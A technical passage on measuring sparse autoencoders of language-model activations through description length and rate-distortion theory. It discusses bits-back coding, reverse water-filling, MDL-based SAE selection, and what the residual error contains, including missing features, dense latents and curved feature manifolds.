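Description length was a weak guide to the size of the dictionary. On a standard test image of boats, pruning left 170 directions and gave 5.13 bits per pixel. Adding directions one at a time gave 34 directions at 5.19 bits, and a faster version of that method gave 20 at 5.22. The largest dictionary was more than eight times the size of the smallest, but its message was less than 2% shorter. If SAEs behave similarly, decompositions with very different features could have nearly the same total length, and small errors in the bit count could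 change which one is chosen.

Ramírez and Sapiro also compared the full charge with an error limit by removing noise from four photographs at two noise levels. One version of their method looked for the shortest code with an error no larger than the known noise. The other minimised the total bits for the code and the error, then restored to the image the part of the leftover error that looked like signal. The version with the limit came closer to the clean image in seven of the eight cases, by 0.1 to 0.9 decibels, while the full charge was faster and left fewer visible artefacts. The known noise level gave the limit a natural value in this test, but an SAE has no equivalent. Before the restoration step, the full charge had left some real signal in the error because describing it with the dictionary would have taken too many bits.

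### Getting bits back

More than one sparse code often works for the same activation. Small changes to a latent's value hardly affect the reconstruction, and two similar directions may work equally well. If four codes are equally good, a sender who picks one uses 2 bits on a choice that carries no information about the activation.

A technique called bits-back coding recovers those bits. Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019), in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding*, explain it for models in which an encoder gives a probability q(z|x) for each code z that might describe the data x. The sender has some other message waiting, and proceeds as follows:

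1. Use bits from the waiting message to select a code z, with probabilities q(z|x).
2. Send x with a code based on p(x|z), the model's distribution for the data given z.
3. Send z with a code based on p(z), its overall distribution.

The receiver decodes z and then x. With the exact x, the receiver can compute q(z|x) and work out which bits of the waiting message led to the choice of z. Those bits have arrived for free, so the net cost is the average of

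−log₂ p(z) − log₂ p(x|z) + log₂ q(z|x)

For an SAE, the first term is the number of bits used for the sparse code, the second is the number used for the residual, and the third is the number recovered. Townsend and colleagues point out that this average is the standard training loss of a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder with a randomised encoder. On images of handwritten digits, their implementation used 1.41 bits per pixel against a theoretical 1.39. The scheme still uses more bits than necessary if q poorly matches the true probabilities of the codes given the data. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding* (Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) shows how to close this gap by drawing several samples of z.

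With bits-back coding, the precision of the latents' values stops mattering. With finer steps, each value takes more bits to send, but the sender also has more interchangeable values to choose from, and the two effects cancel. Suppose a latent's values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, in a code with a noise variance of 0.07. At 7 bits per value, the steps are about 0.08 wide, much finer than the noise's standard deviation of 0.26. An ordinary code does best with steps of about 0.9, where each value takes 4.2 bits, including what the rounding adds to the residual. Bits-back coding takes 3.9 bits at any fine precision. Most of the waste in a 7-bit value therefore comes from excessive precision, which a sender can avoid by rounding more coarsely.

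The bits-back refund requires the receiver to have x exactly. A receiver with only the reconstruction can't compute q(z|x), so it can't recover the bits that selected z. *Video Compression With Rate-Distortion Autoencoders* (Habibian, van Rozendaal and colleagues, 2019) concludes that a lossy code must therefore count all the bits used to send z. With no refund, randomness in the encoder adds bits without reducing the error, so the best encoder picks a single code for each input, as an ordinary SAE does. An SAE's rate can include a bits-back refund only if it also includes the bits needed to encode the residual.

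### Paying for noise

With a step of 0.01, encoding the residual in the GPT-2 illustration takes about 5,200 bits per token, nearly four times as many as the sparse code. Many of those bits may describe fluctuations that no one wants explained. *Structuring Sparsity* tested how much precision matters by rounding the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly fell until the rounded activations explained less than about 80% of the variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy, which is still far less detail than a lossless code records.

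However, a term that every candidate shares does not affect the comparison between them. If the noise has directions of its own, the determinant splits into a factor for the noise and a factor for everything else. The noise then adds the same number of bits to every total and cancels, just as the precision term does.

Noise that shares its directions with systematic error doesn't fully cancel, and it reduces the saving from cutting that error. Suppose that each coordinate has a noise variance of 0.05, and that a better SAE cuts the systematic error from 0.02 to 0.01. The saving is 384 × log₂(0.07/0.06), or 85 bits, whereas without the noise it would have been 384 bits. The smaller saving justifies fewer extra latents to achieve the same cut in systematic error.

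Under the lossless charge, an SAE also gains nothing by using latents to describe the noise, because no code can send random noise in fewer bits, on average, than its entropy. With 25,000 random directions, the best match to a sample of pure noise would typically save at most about 14.6 bits on the residual. The loose bound charges that many bits to identify the latent, and sending its value takes another 7.

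A latent that predicts structured detail the model never uses still shortens the message, and the lossless charge rewards it exactly as much as a latent that the model's output depends on.

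## Tolerating a set amount of error, as a lossy code does

Under a lossy criterion, error within the agreed tolerance adds no bits to the code length. This removes the need to encode noise, but someone has to choose the tolerance. Numbers below without a named source are illustrations, not published results.

### Reverse water-filling

For example, a source might have three independent Gaussian directions with variances 16, 4 and 1. Each bit used to encode a direction divides the error there by four, according to the formula for a single Gaussian. A bit therefore reduces the total error most in the direction with the most error left.

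With no bits sent, the errors are 16, 4 and 1, or 21 in total. The first bit goes to the strongest direction and cuts its error to 4. Two directions now have an error of 4, so each gets one of the next two bits, which brings both down to 1. The strongest direction has then received two bits, the middle one bit and the weakest none, and all three have an error of 1, or 3 in total. Giving each direction one bit would have left errors of 4, 1 and 0.25, or 5.25 in total.

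This procedure is known as reverse water-filling. One number, the water level θ, determines the whole allocation:

error in a direction = the smaller of its variance and θ

bits for a direction = ½ log₂(variance / θ) if the variance exceeds θ, and 0 otherwise

The example has θ = 1. At θ = 4 the code uses a single bit, on the strongest direction, and at θ = 1/4 it uses 3, 2 and 1 bits. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) describes these two extremes in general. With a loose tolerance, only the directions of largest variance get any bits, and with a tight one, every direction has the same error. If the coordinates are correlated, as they are in an activation, *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026) gives the standard remedy of rotating to uncorrelated directions, allocating bits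 there, and rotating back.

The code at level 1 is the best possible at its rate, yet it leaves 3/21, or 14%, of the variance unexplained, twice the FVU of the public GPT-2 SAE. The existence of a residual is therefore not evidence that a decomposition is bad.

Nor is structure in the residual, at least not automatically. The optimal code sends nothing about the weakest direction, so the residual contains all of it. *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) notes that this happens to the lowest-variance components whenever the rate is small. The residual in the other two directions is also partly predictable. According to the formula in *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (2026), the ideal reconstruction of a Gaussian variable with mean zero is

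x̂ = (1 − D/σ²) x + noise

where D is the error and σ² the variance. The reconstruction shrinks the original, by factors of 15/16, 3/4 and 0 in the three directions, and the part lost to shrinkage is a fixed multiple of x. A linear regression that predicts the residual from the activation would explain 1/16, 1/4 and all of the residual's variance in the three directions, or 44% overall. The receiver could not exploit any of this, because the receiver has only x̂, and the residual of the ideal code is independent of x̂.

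The lossless description length is the same for all of these codes. Apart from the terms they share, the residual takes ½ log₂ of the error, in bits, for each direction. At level 4, the code takes 1 bit and the residual takes 2. At level 1 they take 3 and 0, and at level 1/4 they take 6 and −3. The total is always 3 because each bit added to the code removes one from the residual, so choosing among the codes requires an error tolerance.

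### The shortest SAE within a tolerance

Ayonrinde and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing an SAE. They call an SAE "ε-MDL-optimal" if it has the minimum description length (MDL) among all SAEs with a loss below ε. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the tolerance ε, for either the squared error (on held-out data if the dataset is small) or the model's cross-entropy loss.
2. Train a set of SAEs, with different dictionary sizes and sparsities, that all meet the tolerance.
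3. Round the latents' values more and more coarsely until the loss exceeds the tolerance, and keep the coarsest rounding that still passes.
4. Compute the entropy of each latent's rounded values and add these up over the dictionary.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest sum.

The rule excludes any SAE whose error exceeds the tolerance, even slightly. Of the two SAEs compared earlier, the first has an L0 of 65 and an FVU of 0.07, and the second has an L0 of 90 and an FVU of 0.05. With a tolerance just above 0.07, both qualify, and the first ranks higher because its code is shorter. With a tolerance of 0.06, the first is excluded, however many bits it would have saved. Under the looser tolerance, the second SAE's lower error helps it only by leaving room for coarser rounding.

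The second step takes the most compute because it requires training many SAEs to keep one. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding the entropy to the training loss instead.

They tried the rule on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on the images, typically for more than 1,000 passes through the data, and compared settings that reached a squared test error of 0.0150. Rounding each nonzero value to about 5 bits changed the error by about 0.0001, roughly as much as the error varied between the settings.

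Narrow dictionaries needed many active latents per image. Their description length grew in proportion to L0, which suggests that most of the bits encoded the latents' values. The latents looked like small fragments of digits or, in the densest codes, like the blurry patterns that principal component analysis produces. Very wide dictionaries needed only a few latents per image, but identifying each one took more bits, and the latents looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. Dictionaries of intermediate width gave the shortest descriptions, and their latents resembled pen strokes that could be used in several digits.

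Minimising L0 would have led to the whole digits. Counting bits also penalises a larger dictionary. By the simple bound, an active latent from a dictionary of 1,024 takes 5 bits for its value and 10 to identify it. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active latent, so it lowers the total only if it cuts L0 by more than 1/16, or about 6%, whereas any cut would count as an improvement under L0 alone.

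The result is encouraging, but the test was small. The SAEs coded images rather than network activations, and the researchers judged the latents by eye. The procedure also counts only the bits in the sparse code and leaves out the dictionary, which is questionable for such a small dataset. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. At 8 bits per number, every thousand latents in the dictionary would add about 105 bits per image, as many as seven active latents add. Including the dictionary would push the optimum towards narrower SAEs, though not necessarily far enough for the latents to represent fragments instead of strokes.

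Ayonrinde and colleagues also noticed that the description length began to rise at about the dictionary size where dead latents, which never activate, became more common. They did not test this systematically. If the pattern held up, counting dead latents would be an easy way to tell that a dictionary had become too wide.

### The bounce, and attempts on real data

In Anthropic's May 2023 synthetic experiment, described earlier, the plot of error against total information "bounced" at the true number of factors. The researchers varied the L1 penalty and the dictionary size, and fitted the dictionaries with a classical algorithm that alternates between finding sparse codes and updating the directions.

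The curve might turn there because new entries help less once the dictionary contains every true direction. A dictionary that is too small has to combine several wrong directions to imitate a missing one, so adding the right direction can shorten the codes and lower the error at once. After the last true direction, further entries make the dictionary longer for little gain. Solutions with the correct number of directions were on the frontier of the plot. They also recovered the true directions best, as measured by a score that matches learned directions against known ones.

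Anthropic wrote that bounces in real data would be significant evidence of "real features". Ayonrinde and colleagues report "a similar bounce" for MNIST and argue that their experiment was not synthetic. The two curves are not quite alike, because Anthropic let the error vary and counted the bits for the dictionary, while the MNIST comparison fixed the error and counted only the bits for the code. A minimum at fixed error appears whenever reducing L0 further requires dictionaries that grow too fast, which could happen without any true set of features. Handwriting also has no known number of strokes to check the result against.

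The block codes in *Structuring Sparsity* describe the activations of a real network, DINOv3. Reconstruction quality alone could not rank them, because it improved with wider dictionaries, more active blocks and larger blocks. The paper therefore compared their description lengths at a fixed error tolerance of 20% of the variance, a figure taken from its rounding test. Blocks of two to four dimensions had an advantage, which was similar at a 10% tolerance and across all three block designs tested. This agrees with a separate measurement, in which blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used about three on average.

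This is better evidence than the MNIST experiment that description length can identify something about a network's activations, but it identifies the size of a block, not the number of features. The tolerance also comes from rounding, which spreads small errors over every coordinate. An SAE can reach the same 20% error by omitting a few features, and a classifier that depends on one of them may not tolerate the omission.

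### When the curves cross

If the curves of two designs cross, the choice of tolerance determines which design needs fewer bits. For the three-direction source, suppose that a narrow dictionary contains only the strongest direction, and a wide one contains all three but uses one extra bit per activation for naming. The table gives the fewest bits that each needs.

| Total error allowed | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary |
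|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 2.68 |
| 5.1 | 3.66 | 2.96 |
| 3 | impossible | 4.00 |

The narrow dictionary always leaves an error of at least 5, the variance of the two directions it lacks. As the tolerance falls toward 5, staying within it requires describing the narrow dictionary's one direction more and more precisely, until the wide dictionary gives the shorter description.

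Nobody seems to have established how often this happens with real SAEs. When a reader raised the question in an online discussion, the selection rule's developers said they expected crossings if every value gets the same number of bits, but had not tested this rigorously. They initially guessed that a single SAE with adjustable precision would avoid the problem, but it would not in the example above, because more precision cannot supply the narrow dictionary's missing directions. The reader suggested that if one SAE is better at low rates and another at high rates, the first could supply a coarse description and the second the details, and the pair might reveal a hierarchy of features. The developers preferred to look for one SAE, perhaps with a hierarchy built into it.

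A tolerance must also specify which error it limits. Shannon's tolerance applies to the average, which can hide rare failures. If an SAE leaves an error of 0.06 on 99% of tokens and 1.0 on the other 1%, in units of the average variance, the average is 0.0694 and the SAE meets a tolerance of 0.07. An ideal code would not neglect tokens just because they are rare. *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* considers data from several Gaussian sources, each with its own frequency, and finds that a single water level applies to all of them once the source is known. A source's rarity does not change this level because it reduces the source's contributions to the average number of bits and the average error by the same factor. But that calculation does not account for the dictionary. An SAE with a limited number of latents can lower its average error by using them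 for common tokens at the expense of rare ones, and an average tolerance will not reveal this.

### Choosing a slope

Instead of an amount of error, one can fix a price for it and minimise

rate + price × error

The price is the slope of the frontier at the chosen point. For the Gaussian source, setting a price is equivalent to setting a water level, since the best code spends bits on each direction until the next small reduction in error costs more than the price. That point is the same for every direction above the water:

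price = 1 / (2θ ln 2) bits per unit of squared error

A water level of 1 corresponds to 0.72 bits per unit of squared error, and a level of 4 to 0.18 bits. If a sender codes the residual losslessly as noise of fixed variance θ, each unit of squared error adds the same number of bits as at a water level of θ, so the sender chooses the same code as one who tolerates error up to that level. In this case, the two accounts differ in practice only in what θ is meant to represent.

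Bereska and colleagues write their SAE problem in two ways, with a limit on error and as a weighted sum of error and L1. Researchers who tune the L1 penalty of an ordinary SAE are already choosing a slope on a rate-distortion curve, with the rate measured in L1 instead of bits.

Which of two crossing designs is better depends on the slope chosen. At a slope of 0.18, the narrow dictionary in the table has the lower total, 2.62 against 3.62. At 0.72, the wide one does, with 6.16 against 6.33. A slope can also miss a design that a tolerance would select. For example, suppose three SAEs have rates of 600, 900 and 1,100 bits and FVUs of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05. A tolerance of 0.10 selects the second. No slope selects it, because moving from the first to the second adds 100 bits for each percentage point of FVU removed, while moving on to the third adds only 50. Any slope that justifies the first move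 therefore justifies the next one too.

A fixed weight on error, in bits per unit of error, is more convenient than a fixed error limit for comparing layers or models, because removing the same percentage of error may take few bits in one place and many in another. The weight still has to be chosen, and squared error offers no natural value for it.

### Stopping where the rest looks random

In 1974 the mathematician A. N. Kolmogorov proposed a way to let the data decide how much of themselves to describe. It relies on what is now called Kolmogorov complexity: K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x. A model for x is a finite set S that contains it. To send x, the sender transmits a program that lists S, which takes K(S) bits, and then the position of x in the list, which takes log₂|S| bits. The structure function gives the smallest second part for each limit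 on the first:

h(α) = the smallest log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α

The two parts together can't be shorter than K(x), apart from a constant. With a very simple model the total is usually longer, because the position in the list still contains regularities that the model missed. As α grows, the total falls until it reaches K(x). After that, each extra bit of model shortens the position by only one bit. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, call the simplest model whose total reaches K(x) the minimal sufficient statistic. It contains all the meaningful information in x, and larger models add only noise.

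They also prove that, for any limit on complexity, the model with the shortest two-part message is the one for which x is most typical, up to terms logarithmic in the length of x. This is useful because no algorithm can approximate the best achievable typicality steadily from above or from below, but an algorithm can approach the shortest message by finding shorter and shorter ones. A search for short messages therefore finds well-fitting models without showing that the remainder is random.

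*Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* extends the theory to copies with a limited error. If a known fraction of a simple string's bits are flipped at random, the simplest string within that distance of the corrupted one is a good candidate for the original, and the difference between the two is random. The paper also shows that the rate-distortion curve for an individual string can have almost any shape, unlike Shannon's curve, which is convex. In one example, the curve is nearly flat between error rates of 1/6 and 1/3, so doubling the tolerated error from 1/6 saves almost no bits.

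Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so de Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, substituted the output length of a general-purpose compressor. One test image was a black-and-white cross of 64 × 64 pixels with 377 pixels inverted. The compressor needed 3,179 bits for this noisy image, but their search found a 260-bit version that differed from the clean cross in only 3 pixels. The error curve levelled off sharply at that version, and the two-part message was also shortest there, so the method identified the right stopping point without access to the clean image. Listing the positions of 377 inverted pixels adds about 1,810 bits to the 260, which makes the two-part message about 1,100 bits shorter than the compressor's output for the noisy image.

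A greyscale picture of a mouse was harder. With noise added, the method stopped too early and left faint light and dark patches of the mouse in the discarded part. De Rooij and Vitányi attribute this to the compressor, which needed more bits to describe those patches than a plain list of the differences would take. Without added noise, the method discarded nothing, although they saw no serious loss of quality until more than half of the information was gone. Requiring the discarded part to be random was therefore too strict for a viewer who only wanted to recognise the mouse.

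For SAEs, the nearest equivalent would be to add latents as long as they reduce the combined length of the sparse code and the residual, and then to discard the residual. The lossless description length would therefore set the tolerance. This method would stop early, as happened with the mouse, because it would count as noise any structure that the dictionary can't describe briefly, such as a curved or dense pattern that takes many latents to express.

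The rule has a more serious problem with Gaussian data. For the source with variances of 16, 4 and 1, the total length is 3 bits at every water level, so the simplest sufficient description uses no bits. The rule would report the three variances and discard every individual value, because each is a random draw from a known distribution. It would discard even the values in the highest-variance direction, although a network's output could depend on that direction.

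## What the leftover error of sparse autoencoders contains

Whether a sender could avoid sending bits for the residual depends on what the residual contains. Random noise takes the same number of bits in any code. A wider dictionary could move features that the current one lacks into the sparse code. Activations may also contain structure that takes many latents to describe but would take few bits in some other kind of code. Worked figures in this section are illustrative unless accompanied by a source.

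### Error that more latents do not remove

The question came out of a curve-fitting exercise. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and modelled the error as a power law in the number of latents. The fit improved substantially with a constant added. For D latents, of which k are active, the fitted law is

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln D − 0.042 ln k ln D) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

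The right-hand term doesn't depend on D. With 128 active latents it equals 0.177, so if the law held at every width, no dictionary would explain more than about 82% of the variance. At 16.8 million latents the law gives an FVU of 0.231, and doubling the dictionary lowers it only to 0.224. Doubling also adds about one bit for each of the 128 active latents. With a Gaussian residual code and equal variance in every direction, the lower error saves more bits than doubling adds only if the activation has more than about 5,200 dimensions.

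The constant surprised the researchers, who guessed that activations might contain some unstructured noise. They also trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the error on this noise scaled as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 activations. Doubling the number of latents therefore removed less than 3% of the error on noise and about 16% on activations.

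A component with an exponent of −0.04 shrinks so slowly that it looks just like a constant over a limited range of widths. In principle the error can't have a true floor, because an infinitely wide dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* points out. The constant describes only the widths that people can train.

### Predicting the error from the activation

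Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for patterns in the residual. They used public SAEs from Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and from Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped each passage's first 200 tokens, since SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of them and tested the regressions on the other 97,000.

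A regression on the activation generally explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the residual's squared length, but less in the first and last few layers. The token's identity, the number of active latents and the activation's length were much poorer predictors, except that the token did better than the activation in the first few layers. Another regression, for the whole residual vector, explained between 15% and 72% of its variance. That share fell as the dictionary widened and as L0 rose.

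Some function of the activation must predict the residual perfectly, since the SAE computes its reconstruction from nothing else. The surprise is that a linear function does so well. Engels and colleagues explain the result for lengths by supposing that the residual consists mostly of features the dictionary lacks, in nearly perpendicular directions. If a feature is either absent or present at strength s, it adds either 0 or s² to the squared length. A linear probe can reproduce this exactly by reading each feature's direction with weight s. The prediction is less exact if strengths vary. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, it explains 82% of the variance. (The paper gives a correlation of 0.73 for this case, but its formula yields 0.90.)

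Lossy compression alone can explain the result for whole vectors. Gaussian data contain no features, but the ideal lossy code for the earlier source with variances of 16, 4 and 1 still leaves a partly predictable residual. The predictable share falls from 67% at 1 bit to 44% at 3 bits and 11% at 6 bits. Engels and colleagues also found that this share falls as width and L0 increase.

They checked for shrinkage because Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If the regression were only undoing a uniform shrinkage, the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation would be near 1. They measured about 0.5, which rules out uniform shrinkage but not the uneven shrinkage of an ideal code, which shrinks weak directions more than strong ones. In the three-direction example, the equivalent figure for an ideal code, computed from averages, is 0.57.

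The predictable error lengths are better evidence of missing features. For Gaussian data with mean zero, x and −x are equally likely, and the ideal code leaves errors of the same average length for both, so no linear function of x could predict the length. Strong linear predictions require asymmetric data, such as data made up of features that are usually absent and never negative.

### Linear and nonlinear error

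Engels and colleagues call the part of the residual that the regression predicts the linear error, and the remainder the nonlinear error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, widening the dictionary at fixed L0 reduced only the linear error, while the nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation's variance. At other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, although the collection had fewer SAEs to compare there. Raising L0 also reduced the nonlinear error.

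Larger SAEs had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well, though the prediction worsened as the difference in size grew. Adding the length of the small SAE's nonlinear error to the prediction cut the unexplained variance by up to 5%.

To explain these patterns, the paper treats an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense part, which could be noise or anything else that doesn't fit in a few directions. The residual then has three components:

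residual = features the dictionary lacks + dense part + error introduced by the SAE

The introduced error comes from inaccurate directions and values for the features the SAE learned. Engels and colleagues suggest that this error makes up most of the nonlinear error, and that missing features and the dense part make up most of the linear error.

They tested this on artificial activations with known features, made from an SAE's reconstructions. They deleted latents to imitate missing features, added noise to the input to imitate the dense part, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimated dense part correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the output noise. When they built activations from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise. The estimates therefore depend on real features being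 arranged like an SAE's latents.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives some evidence that linearly predictable error contains missing features. It compared Gemma Scope with SAEs trained only on clinical text, both on Gemma 2 9B. The specialised SAEs left less error on that text, and a linear map predicted a smaller share of the error. A dictionary devoted to one field presumably has room for features that a general one leaves out. But a longer code for featureless Gaussian data also leaves a smaller and less predictable residual, so the comparison doesn't establish that the specialised SAEs found missing features.

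Engels and colleagues also compared the two kinds of error directly. They started with one SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60. Its linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and they trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on linear error reached an FVU of about 0.54, and the one trained on nonlinear error reached about 0.59. A language model's explanations of individual latents were also about five percentage points more accurate for the SAE trained on linear error. These differences are modest and come from a single starting SAE.

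Across 329 SAEs, a linear probe predicted the squared length of the linear error much better than that of the nonlinear error. Missing features should have predictable lengths, so the nonlinear error probably contains fewer of them.

The third experiment inserted the reconstruction into the model with one kind of error added back. Each kind restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the error's size, though the linear error perhaps restored slightly more. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's output about as much as its size suggests, so it isn't harmless noise.

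To try to reduce the nonlinear error, the researchers replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that searches for good latents and values for each activation. They kept the same dictionary and number of active latents per token. This cut the total FVU by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. That result counts somewhat against the idea that the SAE introduces this error, because a better search should have removed some of the encoder's mistakes. But the error could still come from the dictionary's directions, which the search didn't change, or the greedy search may have been too weak.

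The paper also tested predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the network. Each SAE's output predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. The original SAE's reconstruction, x̂, predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but the paper warns that this figure may be misleading because the nonlinear error equals x − x̂ minus the linear error, and so partly consists of x̂ itself.

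### What the receiver can use

A regression from the activation to the residual doesn't save any bits by itself, because the receiver has only the sparse code. Suppose an activation consists of two independent Gaussian numbers, a and b, each with variance 1, and the SAE encodes a exactly and omits b. A linear map from the activation predicts the residual perfectly, because the activation includes b. The sender still needs as many bits to transmit b, because the receiver can't apply the map without having b.

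Now suppose a and b have a correlation of 0.8. The receiver can predict b from a, which leaves a variance of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. This shortens the residual's code by ½ log₂(1/0.36), or 0.74 bits. If the residual must be sent losslessly, only predictions from what the receiver already has can shorten its code. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the regressions in this line of work use the same activation that the SAE receives.

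Training should already remove any part of the residual that the sparse code z can predict linearly. If a latent's value were correlated with any coordinate of the residual, a small change to the decoder W would reduce the average of ‖x − Wz − b‖². Once W is optimal, any further prediction has to use nonlinear combinations of the latents or other information. For example, two latents might rarely be active together except when a third feature, missing from the dictionary, is also present, so their joint activity would help predict the residual.

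When a message describes several layers, the receiver may already have codes for other parts of the network that help predict the residual. Suppose these codes predict 10% of the residual's variance in every direction. This saves ½ log₂(1/0.9) bits per coordinate, or about 272 bits per token for the 3,584 coordinates of Gemma 2 9B. Sending another sparse code just for this purpose would not be worthwhile, because a code with 60 active latents out of 16,384 and 7 bits per value would take about 1,260 bits by the loose bound.

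A variance estimate for each token could save bits with far less overhead. Suppose half the tokens have a residual variance of 0.04 per coordinate and the other half 0.10. A Gaussian code that uses the average, 0.07, for every token is too wide for the accurate reconstructions and too narrow for the poor ones. For a 768-dimensional activation, using the right variance for each token saves about 56 bits per token on average, and one bit is enough to specify which variance applies.

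Estimating the error's variance for each token is the best use of the finding that errors vary predictably between tokens, but the sender can simply measure the residual's length and transmit a rough value. Predicting the length from the sparse code would save only the few bits needed to send that value. The main saving depends on how much the length varies between tokens, which can't be determined from the 70% to 95% figure. A variance estimate doesn't change the reconstruction, so it doesn't help under a lossy criterion.

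### Directions that are almost always in use

Engels and colleagues suggest adding a low-rank dense side channel to SAEs. This would be a small set of directions whose values the sender transmits for every token. Because the directions would be fixed, the sender wouldn't need to specify which ones it is using.

Ordinary SAEs already seem to do something similar. Many contain dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, and researchers had suspected that these were training artefacts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, and longer training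 did not reduce the number of dense latents.

Some dense latents track the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or context. Others respond to nouns, verbs and other meaningful words, or promote next tokens that start with a particular letter. Some of this information is necessary at every token, so representing it sparsely would have little benefit. But Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

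Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents, and exactly one member of such a pair is active on every token, each half of the time. Identifying the active latent takes 14 bits per token under the loose bound, but the entropies of the two latents add up to only 2 bits. A dense channel needs 1 bit, for the sign. Most of the apparent saving from a dense channel therefore comes from the loose bound, and a better code for the existing latents would save nearly as many bits.

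Dense latents are part of the reconstruction, but they show that activations contain dense structure, so the residual plausibly contains more of it. If so, a side channel for that structure could reduce the error at a low rate, which would help meet a tolerance. It may not help under the lossless charge, because a Gaussian residual code fitted to the full covariance already encodes dense directions efficiently, as it did for the three-direction source.

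### Curved features

Other structure in the error may be sparse but not lie along a single direction. For instance, a network could represent the days of the week as points around a circle in a two-dimensional plane. Researchers call such features manifolds. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that extra latents kept reducing the loss. The latents tiled the circle, each covering a short arc.

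Tiling uses bits reasonably efficiently. With eight evenly spaced latents, one active at a time at a fixed value, identifying the active latent takes 3 bits, and the FVU is about 0.050. With 16 latents, it takes 4 bits, and the FVU is about 0.013. Each additional bit divides the error by nearly four, close to the factor of four in Shannon's formula for a Gaussian variable.

The main drawback of tiling a curved surface with latents is the size of the dictionary. If the surface has m dimensions, halving the spacing between tiles takes 2ᵐ times as many latents, or 256 times as many for m = 8. Identifying one latent then takes m more bits. A code that sent the position as m numbers would also need about m more bits to halve the spacing, but its dictionary wouldn't have to grow. This difference wouldn't show up in a bit count that leaves out the dictionary.

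Tiling also uses up latents that could represent rarer features. Michaud and colleagues model this by assuming that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is n^−β. If α is smaller than β, the number of features that an SAE finds grows in proportion to its number of latents, N. If β is smaller, the number of features grows only as

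N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. In one of the paper's simulations, where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

It's unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. The paper estimates α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often Gemma Scope latents are active, but under the formula above, the slopes it measured would give a negative α, which the model doesn't allow. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. When feature strength also varied, as it probably does in real networks, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, presumably one for each end of each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this result the strongest argument against the problem arising in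 practice. They also found few near-duplicate directions among Gemma Scope latents, whereas tiling should produce many.

Zaher and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, then estimated the curvature and local dimensionality of each layer's activations. SAEs gained less from extra width at layers with more curvature, and curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers of the 9B model.

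Curvature and dimension rise together in these networks, so the researchers also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary the two separately. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly error fell with width, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest width, 4,096 latents, and dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

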